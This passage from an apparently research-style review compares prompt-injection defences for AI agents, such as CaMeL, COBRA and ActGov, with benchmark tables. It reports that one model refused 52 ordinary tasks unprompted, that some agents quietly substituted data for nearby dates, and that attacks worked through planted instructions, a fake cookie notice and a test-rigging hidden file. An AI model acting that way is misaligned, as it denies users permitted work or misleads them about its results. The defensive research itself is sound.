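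Nor do these results show whether training weakens the pull of a file called passwords.txt, which gives no order for the model to ignore.

### Fixing the plan before the agent looks

CaMeL does not rely on the model to recognise an attack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request but none of the outside data, and writes the plan as a program. A quarantined model reads the outside data but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks security rules before each tool call.

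Suppose a user asks for some meeting notes to be summarised and emailed to a colleague. The program fetches the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them, and emails the result. If the notes contain an instruction to email the company's accounts to a stranger, the instruction may corrupt the summary, but it cannot add a second email to the program.

This defence also prevents an agent from following up useful discoveries that its program doesn't already cover. A debugging agent might list a folder and find old_notes.txt, but it can open the file only if the program already includes that step. The privileged model never sees the list, so it cannot revise the program in response.

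Connecting several protected agents can undo the protection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a main agent had to send a summary of job applicants to someone on Slack. One agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction, and the main agent pasted the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the data to an outside address. The paper's remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, so that the receiving agent's planner never sees the data.

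They tested both designs on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents.

| Model | Successful attacks, no CaMeL | Successful attacks, multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 87% | 73% | 66% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 91% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0% | 78% | 38% | 25% |
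| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0% | 76% | 42% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 28% | 13% | 7% |

The completion rates for Fable 5 cover only the 45 tasks it did not refuse. It refused the other 52 even without an attack, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark as a security test.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most security but also lost the most task performance. GPT-5.5 lost 21 percentage points of task performance with no measured security gain, because none of the attacks worked on it even without the defence, though an adaptive attacker might do better. Most failures under CaMeL happened because the program was fixed before the data was read, and the need for a step became clear only later. Stronger models tended to lose less, probably because they plan for more of what might happen.

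### Agents that use a screen

Planning ahead is harder for an agent that controls a computer through its screen, because a cookie notice or an open window can change every later step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes branches for the situations it predicts. The plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo.

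They report that the design retained up to 57% of the performance of a frontier model, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved, the protected agent solved 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five. Counting tasks this way assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded.

The branches create a new vulnerability. A web page can't add a step to the plan, but it can trick the quarantined model into choosing the wrong branch, an attack known as branch steering. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent's ordinary step for dismissing cookie notices led it to click on the advertisement. The attack works without an instruction because the fake notice looks relevant to a step already in the agent's plan.

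Zingrillo and colleagues built a defence called COBRA that sets in advance which sites, operations and values each branch may use. In their benchmark, branch-steering attacks succeeded 94% of the time against an ordinary agent, 90% of the time against an agent with only a fixed plan, and never against COBRA.

COBRA kept 97% of the fixed-plan agent's task performance, but the fixed-plan agent already performed worse than an ordinary agent. Zingrillo and colleagues tested models on 361 computer tasks, with up to five attempts at each. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell from 51% as an ordinary agent to 39% under COBRA, and Kimi K2.5's fell from 42% to 25%.

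### Permission checks on each action

A permission check can leave the agent free to change its plan. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) intercepts every tool call before it runs and fills in a standard form with details such as whether the task needs the tool and whether an email address came from the user or from a web page. A language model fills in some of the fields, but fixed rules decide whether the call goes ahead. The agent could read old_notes.txt and use what it learned, but the rules could stop it from sending data to an address it found there.

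Such a rule applies no matter what the agent has been persuaded to believe. When the Cincinnati agent installed a tool after reading a forwarded article, the earlier refusal existed only as a message. Cuadros and Maiga recommend that software enforce refusals of this kind.

Zhang and colleagues compared their system with other defences on both benchmarks. These results are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo successful attacks | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn successful attacks |
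|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 6.1% | 77% | 8.6% |
| ActGov | 76% | 0% | 60% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 82% | 0.8% | 22% | 1.4% |
| DRIFT | 80% | 6.3% | 30% | 3.9% |
| CaMeL | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ActGov reduced DeepSeek's task performance on AgentDyn by 17 percentage points, slightly more than the gain of 0.16 in the worked example. It reduced the performance of three other models by 0 to 3 points, so an agent running on one of them would keep most of the gain.

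A new deployment would probably lose more task performance than these results show. Zhang and colleagues refined the rules over ten rounds, with human review, using examples from the same benchmark. The completion rates without an attack are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that the test used all 60 AgentDyn tasks, including those that had helped to shape the rules. When they used rules developed on AgentDojo instead, DeepSeek completed only 10% of AgentDyn tasks. No attacks succeeded, because the system refused most things it didn't recognise.

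### Step and token budgets

A budget limits how much an agent can waste, whether or not anyone recognises the bait. For example, an agent limited to 15 steps cannot take 200 steps on an endless checklist.

Limiting the number of steps an agent can take also stops legitimate tasks that need more steps. In Foerster and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 37.7% of the computer tasks with a cap of 15 steps, while its published score from a separate test with 50 steps was 58.1%. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the cap, but they did not measure whether a lower cap made attacks less successful.

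A cap also can't prevent harm that happens early, and an agent can send a password to a stranger in a single step. When Engländer and colleagues' agents used a planted solution in bug-fixing runs, they typically did so around step 15 or 18, within the first quarter of the run. A cap low enough to prevent this would also have stopped most of the work.

Token budgets might also turn an attack that only wastes money into one that makes the agent fail. The decoy puzzles in OverThink made o1 use about 7,000 extra reasoning tokens, but the model still answered the user. A cap of 2,000 tokens would save most of the money, but it might cut the model off in the middle of the puzzle, before it reached the user's question. No study appears to have measured this trade-off by varying the cap with and without a decoy.

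### Completion tests

An agent that decides from text whether it has finished can be misled by false reports of progress. A completion test instead uses a program to inspect the result, for instance by checking that the software passes its tests or that a payment appears in the bank's records. Messages claiming that the work is almost done do not affect this check.

The test has to be out of the agent's reach and check the right thing. In Mouzouni's experiment, a hidden file made the test program report full marks for any code. A language-model judge is a weak substitute for such a test, because the agent's own account can influence it. Peters-Gill and colleagues removed 29 tasks from one benchmark because nobody could complete them as written. On these tasks, the judge was in effect grading how the agent described its failure, and might have favoured an agent that tried something else.

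They also found that some agents returned data for nearby dates when they could not get data for the requested ones, and let the rest of the plan continue. A program that compared the returned dates with the request would have caught this.

A reliable test of whether a task is complete could improve competence as well as security. Retrying after failures and recognising successes raised the number of tasks solved by Foerster and colleagues' agent from 31 to 62, and such a test would let the agent do both. But many tasks, such as open-ended research, have no result that a program can check. Researchers routinely use checking programs to score agents after a run, but no study appears to have measured how attack success and competence change when the agent uses one to decide when to stop.

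### Why the cost depends on the benchmark

A typical AgentDojo task is to pay the bill in a named file. An agent can work out from the request alone that it must read the file and then send the money. Li and colleagues count only 6 of the 97 tasks as needing a change of plan along the way. Suppose a defence leaves every other task untouched but makes these six impossible. Its measured cost is then

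$$\frac{6}{97} \approx 6\%$$

On a benchmark where every task needed a change of plan, the same defence would prevent the agent from completing any task. Progent comes close to this pattern with DeepSeek, where it reduced task completion by 6 percentage points on AgentDojo and 55 on AgentDyn. Which defence looks better also depends on the benchmark, since agents completed more tasks with Progent than with ActGov on AgentDojo but far fewer on AgentDyn.

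The need to change plans may not explain the whole difference. AgentDyn tasks also take about twice as many steps as AgentDojo tasks, and the agent has 33 tools on average, compared with 20. Li and colleagues found that Progent has trouble assigning the right permissions when there are many tools.

CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn probably overstates how much planning ahead reduces task performance. Li and colleagues describe all 60 tasks as needing a change of plan, but *AutoDojo* (2026) classes 18 of them as fully specified by the request, so an agent following a fixed plan should complete at least some of those. *AutoDojo* leaves CaMeL out of its AgentDyn tests because CaMeL would need extensive rules written for each group of tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues also had to add the exact format of every tool's output to the tool descriptions, because a planner that never sees an output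 can't work out its format. Some of the lost performance may therefore come from a lack of such preparation.

A defence's effect on an individual model also varies between tasks. Multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by 21 percentage points on the AgentDojo tasks and by 8 on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. It lowered Fable 5's scores by 7 and 21 points respectively. Even within one benchmark, COBRA lowered Claude Sonnet 5's score on spreadsheet tasks from 74% to 30% but raised it on tasks in the code editor VS Code from 61% to 78%. Perhaps the steps in the code editor are easier to predict, though there were only 23 of those tasks.

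Benchmarks can also leave out a simple defence, asking the user for confirmation. Agents in AgentDyn often stopped to ask, which counted as failing the task, so Li and colleagues told them to finish without asking. A real user might be happy to answer one question before a large payment.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* covers 116 papers and finds no benchmark for attacks that plant something in an agent's memory in one session and take effect in a later one. Designers therefore have no standard way to measure how well a defence against these attacks works or how much it reduces task performance.

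### Does less exploration lower competence?

Prediction 5 was that reducing exploration lowers task competence. The evidence from the planted-solution study is mixed. Prompts to explore made agents more curious and slightly more successful, but giving them a file editor made them less curious and much more successful.

The worked example suggests how an agent can explore less and still do better. An editor gives the agent a more direct way to fix a bug, so looking around is worth less and v is smaller. This fits the qualified prediction that the loss in performance should be greatest where the agent needs information from outside its usual routine.

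The editor seems to have discouraged agents from investigating, not just delayed them. Among runs that used the planted solution, agents with the editor reached it at about the same point as those without. When Engländer and colleagues gave the editor to a model they had fine-tuned without it, the model was also 14% to 48% less likely to use a solution it had found. They suspect the habit comes from earlier training.

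The security benchmarks support the prediction less directly. CaMeL and Tool Filter reduce task performance far more on AgentDyn, where the agent has to respond to what it finds, but they restrict its actions and may leave its curiosity unchanged. Progent blocked almost all useful tools late in these tasks. Agents need tools to read as well as to act, so the results don't show how much of the drop in performance came from exploring less.

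No study appears to have measured exploration, attack success and competence together. Engländer and colleagues planted only helpful files, and the security benchmarks don't record how often agents investigate useful surprises. An experimenter could plant both helpful and hostile files, then run the same tasks with and without a prompt to explore, and with and without a permission check.

An instruction to investigate every file raised the use of planted solutions from 23% to 37% of runs. If it had the same effect on unexpected files in general, then in the worked example it would increase the average loss per file from 0.05 to 0.07 of a task without a permission check, and increase the average gain from 0.04 to 0.06 with the check.
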